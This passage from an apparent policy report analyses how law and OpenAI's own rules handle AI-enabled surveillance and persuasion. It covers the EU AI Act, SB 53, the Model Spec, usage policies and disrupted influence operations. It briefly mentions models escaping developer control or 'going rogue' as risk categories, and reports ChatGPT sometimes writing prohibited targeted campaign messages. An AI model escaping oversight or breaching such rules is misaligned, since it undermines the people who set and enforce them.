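Suppose a US security agency buys a year of location records for 400,000 phones in one city. The records don't include names, but a phone is usually at its owner's home overnight, so the agency can match many of them to addresses. It then asks a model to describe each resident's routine, including where they worship, which doctors they visit and whether they attended any demonstrations, and to list the people likely to organise protests.

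An analyst who spent 15 minutes on each phone would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. A model could finish far sooner. The agency could have bought the records without AI, but it would never have paid for that much labour. That expense used to give most residents a protection that no statute gave them.

The law probably doesn't stop the agency from making the profiles. Because the agency bought the records, a court might not treat the purchase as a search. Foreign intelligence law mostly concerns interception and compelled disclosure. If the agency is part of the intelligence community, it must follow procedures issued under Executive Order 12333, but the Defense Department's 2016 procedures count information that the public can buy as "publicly available", a category with looser rules.

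The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records federal agencies may keep of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, which include protest and worship. An agency that wanted the list of likely protesters would probably invoke the Act's broadest exception, which covers authorised law enforcement.

An agency's own rules can add protection. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to arrest or search anyone based solely on an AI output. But a 2026 policy change lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including this ban, if the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

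A company that had pledged not to support mass surveillance of a country's own residents would have to refuse this work, even if the purchase were lawful. The agency could still turn to a competitor or run a freely downloadable model. The company also might never find out how the agency was using its model on a classified network. Google's 2018 pledge would have applied less clearly, because it covered only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

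A company that had promised only to respect international law would have to decide whether the profiling was arbitrary. Profiling a whole city without suspecting anyone in particular looks arbitrary under the Human Rights Committee's interpretation. But the company's lawyers could reply that the records were on sale to anyone and that the agency had a legitimate security purpose, and no court would review their answer.

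| | Could the company supply the model? | Who decides? | What could a resident do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge against mass surveillance | No, even if the agency acts lawfully | The company, applying a fairly clear rule | Expose the broken promise, if she finds out |
| Promise to respect international law | Yes, if the company thinks the profiling is reasonable | The company, applying a disputed standard | Dispute the company's reading in public |
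| The law itself | Probably | The agency's lawyers, and perhaps a court later | Sue the agency, if she can show that it profiled her |

### The case for relying on the law

Anyone can read a statute, and voters can remove the legislators who wrote it, but Google's executives replaced their principles without consulting anyone. Laws also apply to every company. If Google refuses to profile the city, a less scrupulous firm gets the contract, but a ban on buying location data would stop the profiling no matter which company supplied the model. Courts can enforce the law against an unwilling government, as the Supreme Court did in *Carpenter*, and no company's pledge has ever bound every police force in the country.

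There is also a democratic argument that a country's elected government should decide how to defend it, and it isn't obvious that a few technology executives should be able to veto a lawful weapon. People who like Google's old refusal might feel differently about a company that refused to help defend Ukraine.

These are strong reasons to want good laws on military AI and surveillance, for which company pledges are a poor substitute, but they don't show that existing law does what the pledges did. The pledges mattered most where the law was permissive, as it is on lawful weapons and probably on purchased data.

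The US government also writes many of the rules that bind it as a customer. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and the president can amend Executive Order 12333. A company that agrees to any lawful use therefore accepts whatever its customer later makes lawful. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against government policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit government use of their products. The text is somewhat narrower, since it requires a pattern of conduct and allows waivers, but it discourages suppliers from setting stricter limits than the law does.

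Courts are least useful on weapons and surveillance, the two subjects of the old refusals. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court declined to judge whether a 1998 missile strike on a Sudanese medicine factory was justified, because it considered that a political question. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. The residents in the example would have the same difficulty, because nobody would tell them about the profiles.

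A company's promise to obey the law adds little, since it already has to. A promise to respect international law can add more, because most of that law doesn't bind companies directly, and a company could use it to judge what its customers do. To make that promise meaningful, Google could state how it interprets disputed rules. For example, it could say that it refuses surveillance the Human Rights Committee would consider arbitrary, even where US law allows it. Google doesn't seem to have published any such interpretation.

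## Legal analysis: what the law requires on manipulation and elections

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it cited two bills it supported, in Florida and California, but didn't claim that existing law covered the risk. A law could replace the old category if it required developers to measure a model's persuasive power before release and add safeguards above some threshold. The European Union now has rules close to this, but the United States doesn't, and neither bill would have changed that.

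### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers a system only if it meets four conditions. It must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Those techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". They must lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

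Selling a chatbot that pretends to be a pensioner's bank and invents a deadline to push her into a worthless investment would meet all four conditions. A chatbot that spends an hour with each of 50,000 voters and changes their votes with good arguments would not meet the first, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban treat open persuasion that respects people's autonomy as lawful. If it lied to the voters instead, it might meet the first three conditions, but it is unclear whether a changed vote counts as significant harm. The guidelines discuss physical, psychological and economic harm, and a changed vote doesn't obviously cause any of these.

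The ban applies to developers as well as their customers, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI's framework never contained a sanction like that. But the ban doesn't require anyone to test a model. OpenAI could lawfully release an extraordinarily persuasive model, provided the product doesn't manipulate people harmfully.

The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections or how people vote. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks and check compliance before sale, which is closer to what OpenAI used to promise. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027. The classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, and OpenAI bans political campaigning with its products, so ChatGPT probably falls outside the high-risk class. That ban is one of the usage rules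 OpenAI offered in place of persuasion testing.

### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The code requires signatories to assess certain specified risks in every case. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counts four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

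The Future of Life Institute's web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The definition covers manipulation of large populations and "high-stakes decision-makers". It includes persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over long conversations and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. Unlike OpenAI's definition of severe harm, it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses.

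Fortune reported that in the spring of 2025, some Members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the Code had made compulsory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final text partly addresses their complaint. It requires companies to assess the risk of manipulation, but it lists false content and risks to democratic processes in general only as examples to draw on when deciding which other risks to assess.

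Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it has to write scenarios in which the model could contribute to manipulation. It must then test the model with state-of-the-art methods, trying at least as hard as a real misuser would, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It compares the results with the risk tiers defined in its framework, which must be measurable and include at least one the model hasn't reached. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company can't go ahead until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. The company also sends the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report justifying the release, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

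This is very close to OpenAI's 2023 promise. It is stronger in one respect, because the regulator has access to the results, but weaker in others. OpenAI had committed to a fixed rule of releasing nothing above Medium, whereas each signatory to the Code sets its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. The duty to use outside evaluators also lapses if a company searches early and finds nobody qualified, which could easily happen in a field as young as manipulation testing.

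A company can also skip the outside tests if a new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", which can be a model that was on the market before July 2025. OpenAI could in principle use GPT-4.5, which it tested for persuasion under the old category. But the new model's scores could be at most negligibly higher than GPT-4.5's on both general and manipulation benchmarks, so few flagship models would qualify.

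### What OpenAI has published under the Code

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI said it intended to sign the Code if the EU's AI Board approved the text. The Board approved it, and the Commission lists OpenAI as a signatory.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its public summary of how it follows the Code. The May 2026 edition has three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI writes that its approach "remains exploratory". OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks.

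On its face, this falls short of the Code in two ways. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, and define tiers for each of the four specified risks. They may use other criteria instead of tiers only for risks outside those four. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have published an assessment of harmful manipulation for any particular model.

One possible defence is that the document is a summary, and the full framework, which the AI Office receives without redactions, may contain more about manipulation. That could explain the missing tiers, but it is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own statement about which risks it estimates.

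OpenAI could also point to its preference for monitoring after release over testing before it. The Code leaves some room for this, since a company that can show equal or better safety by other, more efficient means deserves recognition for it. But the company has to demonstrate that result, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the two methods. The Code also treats monitoring as an addition to testing, not a replacement for it. Google, another signatory, has a threshold for harmful manipulation in its DeepMind framework.

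OpenAI also describes the risk more narrowly than the Code does, in a way that favours monitoring. It mentions distorting human "behavior" but not beliefs. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts that investigators can look for. The Code also covers a model that manipulates one senior official over a long conversation. Searching for coordinated accounts would not reveal such manipulation, but a test before release might show whether the model is capable of it.

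### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to add safeguards or take a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Code is voluntary, so to fine OpenAI the Commission would have to prove a breach of the AI Act itself, and OpenAI could argue that it met the Act's requirements in another way. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office may also be short of staff. In a statement published with the Code, the Code's chairs backed a call to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, and they cited estimates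 that hundreds of models would cross the Act's computing threshold within a few years. The Commission doesn't seem to have brought a public case about manipulation so far.

Even so, this is OpenAI's best legal answer to the question of who now deals with persuasion. The company couldn't have given this answer when it dropped the category, because the Code was still three months from completion.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

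California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Whether these requirements cover persuasion depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft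 if a human did it.

A model that swung a national election would not normally meet this definition, because it could do so without anyone dying or losing property, and winning votes by argument isn't on the list. Fraud comes closer, because the statute counts "theft by false pretense" as theft. A model that defrauded thousands of people of $1.2 billion in one scheme would probably qualify if it acted alone, but probably not if a criminal gang directed it, because humans would be overseeing it. Fraud directed by people seems much more likely in the next few years, and scams were among OpenAI's reasons for tracking persuasion in 2023.

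New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. That version also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the nearest thing in either state to OpenAI's old release rule. Amendments in 2026 removed the bar and brought the definition into line with California's. Neither version covers political persuasion.

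SB 53 may still give California some power over how OpenAI treats manipulation. A large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under this law. If OpenAI had promised in that framework to test every model for manipulation, the state's attorney general could arguably penalise it for skipping a test, though OpenAI could reply that the law concerns only catastrophic risks. But OpenAI has made no promise on manipulation specific enough for it to violate.

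### Election deepfakes in the courts

Most US legislation on AI and elections is about deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. More than half the states have passed such laws. They usually apply to the person who spreads the fake, and some apply to the platform that hosts it.

A federal judge has struck down two California laws on deceptive election content. Both were passed in 2024. AB 2839 banned people from distributing materially deceptive election content near an election, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued, as did the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the social network X. Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he ruled that AB 2839 violated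 the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in early 2026, also in a case brought by The Babylon Bee.

Minnesota's law has survived so far, but on narrow grounds. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in the run-up to an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked a federal judge to block it in 2024. The judge refused in January 2025, because Kohls's labelled parodies didn't fall under the law and Franson had waited too long to sue. An appeals court upheld the decision. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional, and X has challenged it separately.

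Even if every court upheld these laws, they would not replace OpenAI's old category, because they forbid a type of content that a chatbot arguing honestly for a candidate doesn't produce. The rulings matter more for future laws. Political speech gets the strongest protection American courts offer, so a state that tried to limit how persuasive a model may be on politics would probably face the same challenge California did.

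A duty to test models and publish the results would restrict speech much less and so might fare better in court, but it would also be open to challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't force social networks to report how they define and handle categories such as disinformation, because that compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A company that didn't want to publish persuasion scores could try the same argument. In the United States, a developer's voluntary promise may therefore be able to cover things that a legislature can't require, which makes OpenAI's withdrawal of its promise a greater loss there than it would be in Europe.

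### The two bills that OpenAI cited

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI linked to one bill in each state. Neither became law.

The Florida link leads to House Bill 369. According to the Florida Senate's *Provenance of Digital Content* (2025), the official record of the bill, a House committee approved it on 15 April 2025, the day OpenAI published the framework. The House postponed the bill eight days later and withdrew it on 3 May. It formally died on 16 June, the same day as its Senate companion.

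The California link leads to AB 3211, a bill that was no longer pending when OpenAI cited it in April 2025. The California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) shows that the bill went to the inactive file on 31 August 2024, and it lapsed when the 2023–24 session ended. Reuters reported in August 2024 that OpenAI supported the bill, so the link accurately reflected OpenAI's past position, but it was not evidence that anyone was dealing with persuasion in April 2025.

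California passed a provenance law in 2024, but OpenAI didn't link to it. CCIA, a technology trade association, reports that the governor signed SB 942, which requires AI providers to offer free detection tools and include clear disclosures in AI-generated content. The law covers images, video and audio, but not text.

The two failed bills would have done little about a persuasive chatbot. The last version of the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to provenance of digital content* (2025) defined synthetic content as "any visual content" that a generative AI tool had produced or modified, so it did not cover text conversations. The original bill would also have amended Florida's statute on AI in political advertising, but a House committee replaced the text in March, and that part was gone by the time OpenAI cited the bill. The Senate companion kept a clause requiring provenance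 data on AI content that purported to show a candidate.

AB 3211 was broader. It defined synthetic content as "information, including images, videos, and audio", which could be read to include text. But it applied only to providers whose systems could produce content falsely appearing to show real people, places or events, and its stated focus was "photorealistic" material. It also required providers to test before release and send the results to the state, with penalties of up to $100,000 for each intentional violation. The tests checked only whether someone could remove the labels or attach false ones, so a company could have passed with a model at OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion.

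ChatGPT's users would learn nothing new from a label, even if the law required one on every chatbot reply. A label would be more useful on a model-written post from a propagandist, but the propagandist can remove it by copying the text into a new document.

There is also evidence that people who believe a label are persuaded anyway. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested this with about 1,600 Americans, who read AI-written messages on policy questions. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages changed opinions by about the same amount in each group. The study used short messages rather than conversations, and a label might matter more to people who strongly distrust AI. Still,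 the result is evidence against the idea that provenance rules can deal with persuasion itself.

### Duties by jurisdiction

The table lists the rules closest to OpenAI's old category. Only the EU's rules for general-purpose models make a developer assess manipulation before release.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Duty | Trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act ban | Not to sell or use manipulative AI | Manipulation that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
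| EU, general-purpose models | To assess and reduce systemic risks, including manipulation for signatories of the Code | A model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | To publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses, in one of the listed ways | $1 million per violation |
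| California, SB 942 | To label AI images, video and audio and offer a detection tool | More than a million monthly users | $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Minnesota, deepfake law | Not to spread election deepfakes | Intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result | Five years in prison for a repeat offence |
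| United States, federal law | No duty to test models for persuasion | None | None |

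## OpenAI's usage rules and their enforcement record

No US law requires developers to test how persuasive their models are, so people there depend on the replacements OpenAI named in April 2025: the Model Spec, a ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec and the ban several times. It has also published reports on its investigations, and journalists and researchers have made a few checks of their own.

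### The Model Spec's rule on political manipulation

The February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which OpenAI cited when it dropped the tracked category, already contained its main rule on persuasion. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that edition, lists the rule as "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views". It was a platform-level rule, so developers and users couldn't override it. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it intended this edition to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request, so a model should help when none of those reasons applies. Outside politics, the edition restricted persuasion only where it involved a crime or some other listed harm, so a model that follows it will write good sales copy.

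In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) divided its top-level rules into root rules, which are the same for every model, and system rules, which can vary between products. It made the manipulation rule a root rule, so even OpenAI's hidden instructions to a model cannot override it. The model must not produce advice or content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". OpenAI allows political persuasion aimed at a broad audience. In its examples, the model should write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice, but refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic worries to stir up young Britons against their government.

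In another example, a 41-year-old father is thinking of voting for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to decline to tailor its case to him, because otherwise anyone could obtain a targeted message by posing as the target. But the reply OpenAI approves then suggests points that might interest him "as a parent with young daughters", and choosing which facts to show a particular voter is a large part of persuading him.

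The rule applies to businesses that build on OpenAI's models through the API, the interface that connects the models to other software. They can't switch it off, but they can override the default that keeps a model objective with an explicit instruction. Under the Model Spec alone, a pressure group could run a chatbot that argues only the group's side, provided the chatbot doesn't tailor its arguments to particular people or groups.

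By October 2025 OpenAI had also added a broader promise to the Model Spec's "red lines", not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". The promise covers every deployment and isn't limited to politics. It is the closest the Model Spec comes to the scope of the old category, which included scams and marketing. But OpenAI didn't define manipulation or give examples, so it would be hard to show that the company had broken the promise.

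### The reorganisation of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, or people's ability to make their own decisions. Infobae's summary of the change log in *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) includes new guidance on using personal context and memory but doesn't mention the rule on political manipulation, so that rule probably remains. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same.

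In one of the new examples, a user who said in an earlier conversation that he is a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. OpenAI wants the model to give him both sides and not quietly adjust its coverage to his politics. Users can still ask for a partisan account, but Infobae reports that the model must not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This covers a kind of influence that the manipulation rule leaves out, in which the model confirms what a user already believes without anyone trying to manipulate him.

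OpenAI also admitted, in almost the same words, that its models lagged behind the Model Spec in the document's October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the gap: training can lag behind the document, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. Models also sometimes behave well in training for reasons that don't carry over to new cases.

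*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of models against their developers' own rules, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation than on the Model Spec as a whole. A lag in training is a poor excuse for breaking the rule on political manipulation, because OpenAI tries to write the Model Spec no more than about three months ahead of its models and this rule is much older than that.

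### The ban on campaigning and lobbying

OpenAI's usage policies banned political campaigning before the Preparedness Framework existed. In 2023 they prohibited producing campaign material in high volumes, aiming it at particular demographic groups, building chatbots that advocate or lobby, and building other products for campaigns or lobbyists. In January 2024 OpenAI described the ban as one on building applications. According to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Is Banning Politicians From Using ChatGPT in Campaigns*, the company would keep the ban "until we know more" because it was still working out how effective its tools might be at personalised persuasion.

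This was a good reason for a temporary ban, and it called for research into how persuasive the models were. When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category fifteen months later, it cited the ban as one reason the category was unnecessary. By 2026 it was giving a different reason for the ban, that the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

OpenAI replaced its separate rules for different products with a single set in October 2025. The ban's four-part list became a single line, which rules out "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". (Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting.) A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October already includes this line. The ban now clearly covered everyone, including ordinary ChatGPT users and API customers. The same section bars people from using OpenAI's services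 to manipulate or deceive others, exploit their vulnerabilities, or commit fraud, which are the rules OpenAI would need against a firm that talks pensioners into bad investments.

OpenAI restored the detail in a help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which it had published by early June 2026. The article defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may not use OpenAI's tools to create emails, texts, robocalls or personalised advertisements, decide which voter gets which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. These bans apply even if a person checks each message before it goes out. Campaigns may use the tools for research, internal memos, data analysis and slogans, and for drafting a speech that a person will deliver.

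The article makes the rule much clearer but also narrower. Under its definition, trying to persuade people about immigration or taxes isn't campaigning if no candidate, party or ballot measure is involved. It might be lobbying, which the article doesn't define. The definition is also less stable than the policy it explains. OpenAI gives the article only a relative date, such as "7 days ago", and no change log, while the usage policies have a log going back to 2021 and the Model Spec has dated editions.

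The table applies the October 2025 Model Spec and the current usage policies to some typical requests.

| Request | Model Spec | Usage policies |
|---|---|---|
| A speech for a candidate to deliver | The model should write it | Allowed |
| A letter exploiting a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | The model should refuse | Barred as manipulation |
| One fundraising email for a candidate, sent to 100,000 people | The model may write it if it isn't aimed at a particular group | Barred as campaigning |
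| A chatbot that argues honestly for a carbon tax, with no vote pending | Allowed if it doesn't tailor its arguments | Unclear, since it could count as lobbying |
| A chatbot that poses as a bank to sell worthless bonds | The model should refuse if it can recognise the fraud | Barred as fraud |

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November 2026 did not change the line on campaigning, but it added a provision that lets the company grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", with written terms where necessary. The provision gives national security work as an example but doesn't limit exceptions to that field or commit OpenAI to publishing them. There is no sign that a political customer has received one.

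### How OpenAI enforces its rules

The first safeguard is the model's refusal. It works best when the request itself shows what is wrong, as with the letter to the neighbour, and badly when the harm depends on what happens next, because the model rarely has information about the user's situation or what he will do with the answer. A speech praising Candidate X is the same text whether the candidate reads it aloud or someone posts it from 500 fake accounts. OpenAI therefore leaves spam and scams mostly to controls outside the model.

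According to the change log in OpenAI's usage policies, developers once had to wait for the company to review their applications before launching them. OpenAI let them launch without waiting in October 2022 and stopped requiring registration the following month, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. The 2026 rewrite of the policies requires advance approval again for national security, intelligence and law enforcement customers, and for services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. Political users don't need approval because the company forbids what they might want to do and monitors for violations.

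OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) names four teams that look for patterns of misuse and investigate covert operations. OpenAI can restrict or close accounts, and users can appeal. It also refuses political advertisements in ChatGPT, but has promised this only for "this cycle". In October 2026 it began giving pictures of election interference a cartoon style so that people wouldn't mistake them for photographs. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many accounts it has restricted for campaigning, how many users have appealed, or how long it takes to notice a breach.

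### Congressional campaigns and the ban

American campaigns have to disclose their spending, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check compliance with the ban without OpenAI's help. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) reports that the Washington Post examined these filings before the November 2026 midterm elections and found that 39 candidates for Congress had paid for an OpenAI subscription. Two of them reported using it to make advertisements, according to a Turkish account of the findings, Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ seçim kampanyalarının içinde*. About 30 political committees and parties had also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700.

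Campaigns can pay for ChatGPT without breaking OpenAI's rules, which allow them to use it for internal work. The two candidates who mentioned advertisements may only have been looking for slogans. Their filings are still awkward for OpenAI, because they publicly state a use that the company appears to prohibit. Consultants also said that campaign filings understate how much campaigns use AI.

Tests of ChatGPT itself are better evidence. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote fundraising messages aimed at mothers for a candidate who was a female veteran. It later refused the same request, possibly because OpenAI had fixed the problem. But in some tests it wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate and then refused an identical request on the same day, so a user who was refused could have tried again. The Washington Post had found a similar failure in August 2023, when ChatGPT wrote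 messages aimed at suburban women and young city dwellers on behalf of presidential candidates.

OpenAI opened an election "war room" shortly before the vote. According to *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026), it was meant to stop people from breaking the company's terms and its models from going rogue. The precaution was sensible, but the Post's tests took place three months earlier, when campaigns were already raising money and writing to voters.

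### The influence operations that OpenAI reported

The investigations have produced the best evidence that any of the replacements works. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks. That total includes hackers and scammers. The reports describe selected cases and don't give a comparable count of influence operations.

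In its February 2025 report, OpenAI described, among others, a Chinese operation that placed Spanish-language articles critical of the United States in Latin American newspapers, and a network that commented on Ghana's presidential election. In June 2025 it reported ten cases, about half of which were covert influence operations. One promoted the Philippine president on TikTok and Facebook, a Russian one tried to influence Germany's election, and one from China posted on both sides of American political arguments. Most had reached few real people. In October 2025 OpenAI also reported a Russian operation that made video propaganda and a Chinese one that targeted the Philippines and Vietnam.

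OpenAI measures reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company's investigations team. It runs from Category 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to Category 6, for operations that trigger a government response or a call to violence. It measures how far a message travels, not whether it changes anyone's mind, so it can't replace a persuasion test.

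Two cases from 2026 show what refusals and bans can achieve. In February OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake expert institute based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign reached fairly small audiences.

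In October OpenAI reported the most successful operation it had ever disrupted, which it named Dark Clark. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America that was officially devoted to the Indian diaspora there. They recruited local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work was original research by these employees. The operators also made forged emails, fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation but also to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

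OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5, the first operation it had rated so high, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly on its material. According to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, the company believes that in one case the operation contributed to a public dispute between Ukraine and Poland.

The Iranian operation in the same report used seven invented Western journalists to get nearly 100 articles published in about a dozen outlets. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes how the operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitch emails to editors. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4. It rated the operation's social media comments, which attracted little response, Category 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence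 operations*.

OpenAI can fairly say that a persuasion score would not have helped stop either operation. The Russian group used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and its success depended on real employees and a false identity. OpenAI noted that both groups' methods largely resembled those used before generative AI. Investigators who can read what the operators typed are well placed to uncover such a scheme, which no test before release could have done. This supports OpenAI's argument for monitoring, at least for covert operations.

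The Iranian case also shows that monitoring can catch an operation late. The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation had been placing them for about fifteen months by the time OpenAI reported it. OpenAI didn't say when the operators first used ChatGPT, so the time between their first use and its report may have been shorter.

### Operations that outsiders found, and what the reports leave out

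Outsiders have sometimes found influence operations before OpenAI did. Researchers at Clemson University found that DCWeekly, a site in a Russian propaganda network, began using an OpenAI model to rewrite news articles in September 2023. In a 2025 paper, they reported that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects without becoming less persuasive. OpenAI's first report devoted to influence operations, in May 2024, did not include the site. Microsoft exposed an Iranian network known as Storm-2035 in August 2024, and OpenAI said that Microsoft's information had helped it find and ban the network's ChatGPT accounts. Despite the ban, OpenAI reported activity connected with the network again in February and June 2025.

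These cases are too few to calculate a detection rate. OpenAI's reports can't be used to calculate one either, because nobody knows how many operations the company missed. A careful operator who avoids suspicious requests, uses several providers or runs a freely downloadable model may never appear in its records. A rise in reported operations could also mean only that the company decided to publish more.

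OpenAI decides which cases to publish and how much to reveal. In October it did not disclose the number of accounts or identify who was ultimately behind them. It couldn't corroborate all of the Russian operators' claims, and it found that they had asked ChatGPT to look for incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, since it makes the operation look less impressive. But outside researchers can check only the public part of a campaign, such as the articles and fake profiles, because OpenAI keeps the ChatGPT records.

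The reports also cover only people who break OpenAI's rules. An insurer that uses a model to talk customers out of cancelling, or a pressure group that openly argues its case outside an election, can persuade very large numbers of people without appearing in any report. OpenAI's original category would have included the model's skill at this kind of persuasion.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

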